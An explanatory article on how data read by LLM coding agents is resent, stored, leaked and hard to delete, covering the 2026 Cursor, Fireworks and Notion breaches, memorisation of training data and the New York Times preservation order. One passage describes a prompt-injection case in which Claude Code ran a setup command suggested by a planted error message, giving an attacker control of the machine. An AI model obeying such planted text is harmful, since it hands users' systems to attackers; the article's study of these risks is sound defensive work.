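# Irreversible information exposure once data enters a language model agent's context

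## How data enters an agent's context and why it cannot be recalled

Irreversible information exposure is the loss of control over information that begins when a language model agent reads it. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An agent runs such a model in a loop, calling tools that read files, run commands or fetch web pages and taking in the results until it has finished the task. Whatever a tool returns is added to the text sent to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers. Copies can remain on those servers, on the user's disk and in several other places, and the user usually cannot delete them all. The exposed information ranges from passwords in a software project to medical details in a calendar.

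The model cannot open a file by itself, so a second program, the harness, opens it. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) describes the harness as the part of an agent that selects the text for the model, supplies its tools and determines whether a run continues. The text the model receives at each step (instructions, the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls) is its context. Usually, the harness runs on the user's computer and the model runs on the servers of another company, the provider, so a file on the user's disk has to cross a network before the model can use any of it.

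### The tool-call loop

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on that company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, and other software acts on it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows one such request through Codex, the coding agent made by OpenAI:

1. The harness sends the provider its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, which here asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file.
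2. The model replies with a request to run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file.
3. The harness runs the command on the user's machine and appends the printed text to the conversation.
4. The harness sends a new request, which contains everything in the old one, the model's tool call and the output of the command.
5. The model asks for another tool, and the cycle repeats, or it answers the user.

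Some tools run on the provider's servers. When Claude searches the web or fetches a page through Anthropic's own tools, the result normally reaches the model before the user's software receives anything, so a filter on the user's side cannot screen the result first.

The harness resends the history because the model keeps nothing between requests. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small teaching agent with an 18-line loop. Ark appends each tool's output to a list and rebuilds the context from that list before each request. OpenAI's API lets a request refer to an earlier response instead, but Codex does not use this option. According to Bolin, one reason is that the provider would have to store the conversation, which conflicts with zero data retention. Under that contract term, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering,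 with stated exceptions. The harness therefore either resends a file's text with every request or relies on the provider to store it between requests.

### A password in a 40-request session

Suppose a web application rejects a correct login, and its developer asks a coding agent to find out why. The agent runs the tests, searches the code, and then uses a tool to read the application's configuration file, which contains the database server's name, the database name and the database password. The cause is a misspelt server name. The agent didn't need the password, but the tool returned the whole file.

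Request 6 carries the password to the provider. The repair, the new tests and a few follow-up questions take the session to 40 requests. Unless the harness trims the context, every request from 6 to 40 includes the password, so the provider receives it 35 times. Without trimming, a session of N requests sends a file's contents N − t times if the agent reads the file after request t.

In *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, Mason (2026) measured this resending in 857 real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His "amplification factor" is the average number of later turns a tool result stays in context, weighted by the result's size. For a session with a single read, it equals N − t. The median was 84.4 in main sessions, where a person talks to the agent directly, and 12.8 in the much shorter sessions of subagents, which are separate agents that take over part of a task in their own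 context. If an agent reads at an even pace, the factor should be about half the session's length, and Mason found a ratio of roughly 0.5. All the sessions came from one heavy user, and only 59 were main sessions, so a typical figure for other people may well be lower.

In the conversations Mason analyzed, tool results made up 79.4% of the bytes and the user's own words 7.9%. Developers who check only what they type are therefore checking a small fraction of what they send.

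Harnesses can shorten older tool results, and Lewis tested one that does so once the estimated prompt fills half the available space. In one saved run, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512 in the model's context, but the full result stayed in the saved record. The harness keeps the beginning and end of each shortened result, so a password on the first line of a file could remain in the context.

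Codex uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter stand-in. In an early version, the harness sent the existing conversation to the model and asked for a summary. If it had done this after request 20 of the example, it would have sent the password 16 times, once in each of requests 6 to 20 and once in the request for the summary. If the summary repeated the password, later requests would have sent it too. The current version receives an encrypted item from OpenAI's servers instead of a readable summary, so the developer cannot check whether it still contains the password.

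### Where a copy may rest

Sending is only half of the exposure. After the session, a copy of the password may sit in any of these places:

- Local trace: Claude Code writes whatever passes through a tool to an unencrypted transcript on the user's disk, Anthropic warns.
- Provider logs: the provider may store requests and replies for a period that its terms fix.
- Prompt cache: the provider's servers may keep intermediate results for the start of a prompt, to make a repeated start cheaper.
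- Telemetry: an employer can export records of tool activity to its own monitoring system, as Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains.
- Subagents: the first agent can pass the password on with a subtask, and the subagent leaves a transcript of its own.
- Summaries and memory files: a note that the agent keeps for later sessions can repeat what it read.
- Training data: Anthropic trains new models on consumer sessions, including coding sessions, if the account's setting allows it, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

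Few sessions will reach all seven. Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' code or prompts unless they choose to provide them for that purpose, and the usage metrics that Claude Code sends to the company by default contain no code or file paths. Users can open other routes with one click. For example, agreeing to share a session after a satisfaction survey uploads the transcript, any subagent transcripts and the raw log. Anthropic's software first masks keys and tokens that match known patterns but otherwise sends file contents unchanged, so it may miss a database password that somebody made up by hand.

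### Exposure without an attacker

Security writing about agents mostly concerns theft. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, uses "exfiltration" to mean the unauthorized transfer of sensitive data from one context to another, and focuses on attackers. A common method is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads to redirect what it does. UT Austin's *Protecting secrets*, a set of teaching slides, describes a related case from June 2026 in which researchers asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent ran a setup command recommended by an ordinary-looking error message, and the command fetched instructions that gave the attacker control of the developer's machine.

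The configuration-file example involves no attacker. The developer made a reasonable request, the agent read a relevant file, and the provider answered correctly. The threat model in *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) is based on this situation, with a provider that runs the model faithfully but may retain what it receives. The paper's motivating case is also routine. An agent listed the running processes during debugging, one process had an access key in its command line, and the key entered the transcript and stayed there for later turns.

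Such accidents are common in skills, add-on packages that give agents extra instructions and scripts. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) analysed 17,022 skills and attributed 73.5% of the vulnerabilities it found to debug logging, in which a programmer prints values to check that a script works. This output used to go to a screen, but agent frameworks feed it into the context.

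Defences against injection therefore do not reduce this exposure. An agent that resists every planted instruction still sends the password 35 times. The two problems combine later, because an intruder who gains access to a stored session can see whatever the agent read.

### Forgetting, clearing and deleting

A developer who notices the password in the conversation might tell the agent to forget it. The harness appends that instruction to the context and sends the whole context as request 41, which transmits the password to the provider for the 36th time. The model may reply that it has forgotten the password, but it has no access to the logs, so its reply does not change them.

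*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) tests requests to forget on commercial chatbots. ChatGPT mentioned a fact in the next exchange after the user asked it to forget it. With Microsoft's Copilot, the user also removed the fact from saved memories, and Copilot said it would not retain it, but it still retrieved the fact from the chat history. Google's Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but its later replies still revealed the deleted information. These are individual demonstrations and don't establish a failure rate, though the mechanism behind them is general.

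Ohrimenko states that mechanism formally. A message m "taints" every reply that the model generated with m in its context, then every reply generated with one of those in context, and so on. The set of messages to remove is

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ whose context included m.

For the configuration file, the set contains the file and all 35 replies that followed. The definition is strict, as Ohrimenko concedes, because most of those replies will not mention the password. It also covers less than a worried developer would want, because a message counts as deleted once the system stops showing it to the model, even if the stored object survives.

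Clearing the chat to start with an empty context stops the resending, but leaves the earlier transcript and the provider's logs unchanged. Deleting a chat from an account removes more. OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* says that a deleted chat disappears from view immediately and is removed from the company's systems later, with exceptions. Each deletion covers only one place, so for a fact that ChatGPT has remembered, OpenAI tells users to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, stored files and connected apps.

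### What irreversible means here

To undo an exposure, the person whose agent read the file would have to list every copy, delete each one and verify the deletions. By this definition, the exposure is irreversible for that person if they cannot do all three, even if every copy is eventually deleted. A provider may well erase its logs on schedule, but the developer in the example would still have only the provider's word for it.

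Some copies are easy to miss even on the machine where the agent runs. If anyone there has run Claude Code's memory-dump command, the resulting file contains the full conversation and any credentials the process held, and Anthropic's clean-up command does not delete it. Copies held by other people are even harder to track. The study of agent skills found that secrets developers had removed from 107 code repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies of those repositories. *Beyond Data Privacy* notes that deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not remove its public share link.

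Verification is the weakest of the three. Asking the agent about a fact and getting no answer proves little. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, survey 180 sources on agents that learn from their users and conclude that a system's failure to use a fact does not establish that anyone has cleaned up the state derived from it.

### Revocable and non-revocable information

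The developer can still protect the database by replacing its password and cancelling the old one, a step known as rotation. Every copy of the old password then becomes useless at once, including copies nobody knows about. Rotation works because the password is useful only while the database accepts it, and the developer controls the database. UT Austin's slides list revocation as the first step after a leak and searching for copies as the second, because "deleting a file does not invalidate a token". The slides list agent transcripts among the places to search.

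Lin and colleagues give an example involving medical information, which cannot be replaced once exposed. A scheduling assistant stores a user's medical restriction and uses it to propose an appointment. The cloud host can observe the memory access, the booking service receives the chosen time, and a later session can recover the restriction from a summary. Trade secrets and the text of private letters are also irreplaceable, as is the information in some file paths, such as Xia and Park's example of a folder named "legal" that holds a document called "layoff_bob".

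Information is revocable if someone can make its copies worthless without finding them, and non-revocable if the copies remain harmful. Credentials are not always fully revocable. Replacing an encryption key does not protect old files that a stranger has already copied, because the old key still opens them. Changing a password does not undo what an intruder has already done with it, and if the intruder used it to copy customer records, a revocable exposure has led to a non-revocable one.

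The configuration file held both kinds of information. Rotating the password, or using a credential that expires by itself, makes the exposed password useless. The server and database names, which might identify a client, remain in every copy even after the password no longer works. They have to be protected before the provider receives the text, either by keeping the agent from reading the file or by using software on the user's side to remove or replace the sensitive parts.

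## The Cursor breach and the use of agent sessions as training data

In the autumn of 2026, an intruder found working credentials in stored agent sessions and used them to break into systems at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor had kept the sessions because its terms allowed it to train models on them. It had also shared them with Fireworks AI, a supplier that runs and trains models for other companies, and the intruder got in through that supplier.

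### From a storage key to a malicious extension

According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, the attack went through five steps:

1. The intruder obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and that Fireworks had exposed.
2. The key opened an online storage folder, or bucket, containing agent traces, which the intruder copied. Most dated from 2025, and all came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, the setting that excludes a user's sessions from training.
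3. A small number of traces contained credentials that nobody had redacted. With these, the intruder entered several online software tools that Cursor used.
4. In those tools, the intruder reached archived source code, customer support data and emails, contact details, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
5. On 29 October, the intruder used another stolen credential to place tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an add-on for code editors, in the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace.

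The key to the bucket was read-only, so its holder could copy files but not change them. This standard precaution protected only the bucket, because some of the files contained further credentials. By the fifth step, the intruder was publishing software to Cursor's users.

Many of the credentials were probably old. Any credential from a 2025 trace had been stored for at least nine months when the tampered extension appeared. At least one of the stored credentials still worked. Some opened tools that Cursor used, which suggests that the bucket included sessions from Cursor's staff or someone else with access to those tools. Cursor doesn't confirm this or explain how the credentials entered the sessions. People may have typed some of them, and agents may have read others from files.

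It is also unclear how the intruder got the first key. According to the supplier's first bulletin, summarised in a security engineer's reconstruction, *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), somebody had used internal Fireworks credentials to read the settings of customers' evaluation jobs, including keys and tokens stored there as secrets. Cursor's key might have been one of them, but neither company has said so.

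Fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode had traces exposed, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed, which let one program use another company's service. Cursor does not give the total number of people in either group. The malicious extension was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received it.

Those 5,000 may have had no sessions in the bucket. Cursor reports that the theft did not include prompts or code from people who used Privacy Mode, but they could still have downloaded the extension. A person's risk therefore depended partly on what other people's agents had recorded.

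### What Cursor could repair

Cursor cancelled the Fireworks key, moved its model traffic to other suppliers and replaced every exposed credential it found, starting with the most dangerous. It then replaced all the credentials in use on its internal systems, even where it had no evidence of exposure. Replacing so many credentials is disruptive, but it meant Cursor didn't have to search for the intruder's copies. Where customers' keys had leaked, Cursor emailed their administrators a list and asked the services that had issued the keys to revoke them.

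Cursor took several other measures that should make a future theft less useful. It now restricts credentials to expected network locations where its suppliers' systems allow this. The bucket key had worked for an outsider, so in practice it was a bearer credential, usable by anyone who held it. Cursor also added automatic scanning for secrets to its code repositories and other internal data. It rebuilt the extension marketplace, redeployed its production systems and hired outside investigators. Cursor last saw activity from the intruder on 1 November and blocked it.

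None of this recovers the archived source code, support emails or conversation summaries. Cursor's list of completed measures does not include deleting the stored traces. Cursor cut off Fireworks' access to them, which prevents another theft by the same route but does not affect the copy the intruder already has. For people who installed the tampered extension, removing it may not undo everything it did to their machines.

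### Notion's chats at the same supplier

Notion, which makes software that organisations use for shared documents and databases, also lost data at Fireworks (Notion, 2026). The intruders obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces. Notion had saved these chats for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use AI, and had sent them to Fireworks' models to be sorted into categories, not to be answered. A user who asked Notion's assistant a question would have had little reason to expect the chat to be saved and sent on for this purpose.

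The dates show how little a deletion can achieve once somebody else has a copy:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion about a theft of data, which turns out to be synthetic test data |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data in Fireworks' system |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns that the intruders may have taken customer data as well |
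| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which data the intruders took |
| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers |

Notion acted quickly, before it knew that customers' data was at stake, but still too late. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *Notion AIのチャット記録、委託先Fireworks AIへの不正アクセスで流出 認証情報の変更求める* (2026), summarises a later bulletin in which Fireworks dated the intrusions to between 3 August and 7 October and between 23 and 30 October. Whichever intrusion reached the chats ended at least five days before Notion's deletion.

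For most affected workspaces, the transcripts carried no names or workspace labels and left out the results of tool calls. Mason's measurements suggest that leaving out tool results removes a great deal of what the assistant read. But the transcripts included the assistant's replies in full, as 日本時事新聞 explains, so any passage it had quoted from a page stayed in. This illustrates Ohrimenko's point about tainted replies, since the answer keeps content from a source document that is no longer in the record.

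Notion calls the unlabelled chats "unattributable". Cornelißen (2026) responds in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* that the missing label does little to help someone whose chat contains a client's name, a draft contract or a password. That seems right, especially for credentials. A thief who finds an API key often needs to know only which service issued it, and many keys have a distinctive format.

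Notion searched the stolen data for such keys. On 11 November it disabled the keys to its own service, and on 12 November it reported other companies' keys to the companies that had issued them. In *Notion Breach Fallout*, the security journalist Gonzales (2026) identified the exposed third-party keys as the new development in the case. Reporting a key is useful because its issuer can cancel it without waiting for a customer to read an email, but there is no equivalent step for a stolen draft contract.

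The ride-hailing company Uber reported a third loss, of drivers' licence data, from a cloud environment it had built for the supplier. As far as the public record shows, no agent session was involved. All three companies point to Fireworks, but David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind all three cases.

### Whether zero data retention protected anyone

Fireworks had promised Notion zero data retention in its contract, so it should not have had Notion's chats. But Cornelißen quotes Notion as finding, after an investigation, that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used." An endpoint is the address to which a customer's software sends its requests.

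Notion makes a similar promise to its own large customers, and the two are easy to confuse. Notion's promise covers requests that it passes to outside model companies, but excludes features that need stored data, such as chat history and Insights. A customer who read the terms carefully could therefore have concluded correctly that Notion would store the chats, and still have expected Fireworks to keep nothing.

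Fireworks gave a different account in its bulletin of 9 November. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), the company said that its inference service (which answers requests to a model) and two other products keep no data by default, and that it had found no evidence that their prompts or outputs had leaked. By this account, the intrusions did not expose traffic under zero data retention. The bulletins do not mention Notion or explain why its chats were there.

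A remark by Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, may help reconcile the two accounts. EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026) reports her saying that batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests together as a file, depend on storage. Fireworks offers an account-wide setting that blocks such jobs, but it is off by default, and turning it on does not erase files uploaded earlier, which the customer has to delete.

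Sorting thousands of saved chats into categories is a natural task for a batch job. If Notion ran it that way, the chats could have stayed in files while the ordinary inference service stored nothing, as Fireworks claims in its bulletin. This is a guess, since neither company has confirmed it, and Notion maintains that its contract barred retention in any case. Either way, "no evidence that zero-retention traffic leaked" covers only the traffic that the supplier did not in fact store, and customers may be wrong about whether that includes theirs.

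Fireworks also repeatedly revised its findings. In October it reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. On 9 November it said that datasets, billing information and incomplete model weights had been accessed for some accounts, and it reported no successful intrusion into customer-facing systems after 25 October. On 17 November it said that the second intrusion had lasted until 30 October and that the intruders had taken the account and billing information of every account created before that date. Investigations often widen as they proceed, but a customer who relied on the October statement would have replaced too few keys.

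The intruders probably wanted credentials more than conversations. Fireworks linked the attacks to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to language models and resell it. Google's investigators have seen such thefts cost a victim more than $100,000 in a day (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Criminals who resell access have an obvious reason to search any agent traces they find for keys.

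### Who trains on agent sessions

Cursor had the bucket because agent sessions are valuable training material. The trace of a session records what the developer wanted, which files the agent opened, what it tried and whether it worked, and a company can use thousands of these traces to train a better model. The data Notion lost at Fireworks also included data that customers in an early-access programme had volunteered for training experiments.

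Whether a provider trains on customer data depends mostly on the kind of account. Providers usually do not train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) repeats that the company does not train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in, and Anthropic has an equivalent rule for its commercial customers.

By contrast, training on personal accounts is opt-out, or close to it, at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic did not train on ordinary consumer chats until August 2025, when it asked users of its free and paid personal plans to choose whether to allow it, with the switch already turned on. The choice covers Claude Code sessions on those accounts. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms let it train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user turned off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Cursor's policy depends on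 whether a session ran in Privacy Mode rather than on the type of account.

As a result, the same agent reading the same configuration file can fall under opposite rules, depending on which account the developer logged in with. An employer's contract that forbids training does not cover an employee who uses a personal subscription at work.

Opting out of training can also protect sessions from theft. Privacy Mode kept its users' sessions out of the set that Cursor stored for training, so the intruder could not copy them from the bucket. Opting out late offers less protection. Under Anthropic's 2025 terms, turning off the training setting stopped the use of chats in future training but did not remove them from training already under way or from finished models, so part of a session may remain in a model after the user opts out.

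### How a model memorises a secret

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it becomes better at predicting the next piece of text. The model mostly learns general patterns, but it sometimes also learns a particular string well enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation.

The standard test goes back to *The Secret Sharer* (2019), by Carlini, Liu and colleagues. They planted random strings, known as canaries, in a model's training data. A canary might be the phrase "the random number is" followed by nine random digits. Because those digits appear nowhere else, a trained model that prefers them to other digits must have learned them from the planted text. The researchers ranked the planted number among all the possible ones by how likely the model found each, and defined

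exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ (rank),

where |R| is the number of possibilities. Nine digits give a billion possibilities. If the model finds the planted number likelier than any other, its rank is 1 and its exposure is about 30 bits. At rank 1,000, the exposure is about 20 bits, and an attacker who tried the model's favourites in order would need 1,000 guesses. Without any memorisation, the number would typically land near the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit.

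A later paper, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), found that memorisation rises with model size, the number of times a string occurs in the training data, and the length of the preceding text an attacker can supply. Repetition is the worrying factor for agents. If a company trained on each request separately, the 40-request session would contribute 35 copies of the database password. Training on the final transcript alone, or removing duplicates first, would avoid most of the repetition.

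*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 3.6 gigabytes, far less than the text it trains on. The model therefore cannot retain everything, which helps explain why most strings are safe. But some are retained, and an average gives no assurance about any particular password.

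A model can memorise text almost in full if that text occurs very often in its training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, although the models tested had not memorised most books to that degree. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed et al., 2026) reports recovering most of the same book from some commercial chatbots, so the filters around a commercial product do not reliably prevent extraction.

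A database password may appear in only one private session, unlike a famous novel, which has been copied all over the internet. The closest evidence on credentials comes from public code. In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2024), Huang and colleagues removed credentials from files on the code-sharing site GitHub and asked commercial code-completion tools to fill the gaps. Some of the suggestions were real credentials from public repositories, which shows that models can memorise keys and give them to strangers.

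The attack is harder to repeat on private sessions. The researchers had the surrounding code to use as a prompt, and they could check the suggestions against the public originals. Someone looking for a secret from an unknown developer's session would have to guess the text around it, then separate real keys from the plausible fakes that models also produce. Testing each candidate on its service would show whether it was real, but would also tend to attract attention.

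### Taking a secret out again

The dependable way to remove a string from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain from an earlier point. Retraining a large model costs far too much to do each time somebody finds a password. Researchers have therefore worked on unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

Unlearning can work on secrets in code, at least by the usual tests. In *Scrub It Out!* (2025), Chu and colleagues collected sensitive strings that code models had memorised and trained the models to unlearn them while preserving the surrounding code. The models became much less likely to reproduce the secrets and kept most of their programming ability.

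However, a model that no longer produces a string in a test may still contain it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues took models that had undergone unlearning and rounded their weights to fewer digits, which is routinely done to make models cheaper to run, not to attack them. For unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness, the average share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that remained rose from 21% to 83%, probably because these methods change the weights so slightly that rounding cancels the change.

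Borkar and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) that when they removed some people's details and retrained the model, the new model could reproduce other people's details that the old one had not. A company that honours one person's deletion request may therefore slightly increase the risk of exposing someone else's details.

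Preventing memorisation looks more promising than reversing it. Google trained VaultGemma (2025), a model with a billion parameters, using differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one training example and adds random noise. Its developers detected no memorisation in their tests, but the method made the model less capable. They compared its performance with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The privacy guarantee also applies only to a single sequence of about a thousand tokens (words or parts of words), so a password that occurs in 35 sequences gets weaker protection.

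### The stored sessions are the better-documented danger

There is much stronger evidence of harm from stored training data than from trained weights. At Cursor, an intruder copied traces, found credentials that worked and used them against the company and possibly its users. The studies of weights show that training data can be extracted, especially text that occurs many times, but none of the studies described here recovered a secret from a private agent session through a commercial model.

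The difference makes sense because a stored trace contains the exact password next to the name of the server it opens, so a thief can find it with an ordinary text search. Weights contain at most a faint and partial record of the password, mixed with everything else the model has learned. Companies also tend to guard the weights of their best models closely, but they may give traces to suppliers, as Cursor did.

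For credentials, the most urgent step is to clean or delete the stored sessions. A company that filters secrets only when it prepares a training run leaves the raw traces as dangerous as before. Rotating the credentials makes the old ones useless, whether they remain in stored sessions or in a model trained on them.

The balance is less clear for a diagnosis or a trade secret. The company can delete its own stored traces, but if it has already trained on them, it would have to rely on unlearning methods that routine compression can undo. The weaker evidence about weights is little reassurance, because such a secret may still matter in ten years, when extraction methods will probably be better.

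## The order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats, and provider retention terms

For four and a half months in 2025, a federal court in New York required OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted. OpenAI fought the order from the start. The order also covered OpenAI's API, which many agents use. A court order can thus prevent a provider from erasing a customer's data on schedule, even when the provider intends to.

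### Why the publishers wanted deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of Times articles to train models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other publishers brought similar cases, and the group now files jointly as the News Plaintiffs. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs, the records of its answers, to show how often it reproduced articles.

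In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting those logs. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or make them anonymous. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, Wang therefore ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (*Order*, 2025).

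OpenAI objected that it already held tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little, and that the publishers were overriding users' privacy on speculation. The first objection holds only if deleted chats resemble the rest. In her second *Order* (2025), issued three days later, Wang returned to a hypothetical user who found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuit and deleted everything. If many users did that, the surviving logs would understate the copying. District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, accepted this in June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they may be infringing copyright, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports.

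The order was so broad partly because OpenAI had told the court it could not pick out the chats that contained the publishers' articles, which would mean that saving those chats required saving everyone's. The News Plaintiffs (2026) call that statement false in a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026. They allege that OpenAI searched its API logs for copied articles shortly after the Times sued, and that it had tools for searching large sets of conversations. If they are right, a much narrower order might have been possible, and most users' deletions could have gone ahead. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

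### Covered and exempt products

The order applied to only some of OpenAI's products, as Lightcap (2025) explained to users on the company's behalf in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*. The page also gives the retention terms OpenAI would otherwise have followed.

| OpenAI product | Ordinary terms in 2025 | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | OpenAI removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it | Yes |
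| ChatGPT Team | OpenAI removes deleted or unsaved chats within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators set the period; OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days | No |
| API | OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days; other storage depends on the features used | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI does not log inputs or outputs | No |

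The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI kept no records of their requests and did not have to start. Enterprise chat logs did exist, but Wang clarified at a hearing on 27 May that her order excluded them. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI maintains that it does not have "possession, custody, or control" of those logs, the usual legal test for whether a party must hand over evidence. Enterprise customers therefore depended on a legal position that another court might reject.

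If the developer with the misspelt server name had run the 40-request session through the ordinary API on 1 June 2025, the order would have required OpenAI to keep the 35 copies of the password in its logs. OpenAI would normally have removed them by early July.

### What became of the logs

Wang told OpenAI at the May hearing that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). The duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the parties, recorded in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

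Under the agreement, OpenAI must keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. For example, it must still keep a chat that a user in Chicago deleted in July 2025. OpenAI also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had named, many of them little-known news sites, regardless of where the users are. The agreement sets no date for destroying any of this data.

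In October 2025 Lightcap described the remaining material as "limited historical" data from April to September that only a small, audited legal and security team could access. The data starts in April, a few weeks before the order, probably because OpenAI holds data marked for deletion for 30 days before removing it. Chats that users deleted in the second half of April would still have been stored on 13 May.

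The publishers now allege that OpenAI continued deleting logs after the order. OpenAI evidently kept some, since the agreement mentions separate tables it created in response to the order, but the two sides disagree about the rest. A user who deleted a chat that summer could read OpenAI's announcement that it was keeping such chats and, a year later, the publishers' claim that it had continued deleting them. The user could not check either statement from their account.

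### Twenty million chats as evidence

In a separate dispute over access to chat logs, the publishers first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and offered 20 million, which they accepted as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and proposed searching it for relevant conversations instead. Wang ordered production of all 20 million, after OpenAI had removed identifying details. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026 and rejected the privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

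In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) had called this one of the largest transfers of private personal information a federal district court had ever ordered. It argued that the publishers had themselves conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, might support their claim. The News Plaintiffs (2025) replied that privacy was "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

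Measuring how often ChatGPT reproduces articles also requires the chats in which it did not, so the tiny percentage does not settle the matter. OpenAI could have done the counting itself, which would have exposed far fewer conversations, but the publishers did not trust a search run by the company they were suing.

Removing names was also difficult. In December 2025 OpenAI produced the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. It had used an AI tool and added further layers of masking. Wang called the number "mind boggling" and the result unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Lighter masking leaves more of the evidence readable, and probably more of the private detail.

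The sampled chats seem to have come mainly from people who had not deleted them. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals before production, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The plaintiffs describe those deletions as a breach of the court's order, but deletion may have kept the lawyers from seeing what those users wrote.

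Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing books and articles. The News Plaintiffs' motion describes a dataset of 78 million conversations from which OpenAI had already removed identifying details. The two sets may overlap. OpenAI told the court that everything in the copies the publishers wanted was also logged elsewhere. This is a fair answer to a complaint about missing evidence, but it is less reassuring for users, because deleting a chat from an account might not remove a copy that no longer carries the account's name.

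As of 2 November 2026, the court in the underlying case had not yet ruled on whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### When the 30 days begin

OpenAI's 30-day retention period for API logs starts when the request is made, so the logs expire without any action by the customer. For personal ChatGPT accounts, the 30 days start when the user deletes a chat, and OpenAI sets no end date for keeping chats that aren't deleted. In both cases OpenAI reserves the right to keep data longer if the law requires it, and the preservation order fell under that exception.

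Anthropic and Google had comparable terms in 2025 but kept some data much longer. Anthropic stored consumer sessions for up to five years if the user allowed training and for 30 days otherwise. It normally deleted commercial customers' API data within 30 days. If its safety systems flagged a session as a breach of its usage rules, it could keep the text for up to two years.

Google kept consumer chats with Gemini for 18 months unless the user chose another period. Human reviewers read some of them, and Google could keep the reviewed chats, detached from the account, for up to three years even if the user deleted the originals. It stored prompts and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days to look for abuse. All three companies revise these terms often, so a customer should check the current text before relying on these figures.

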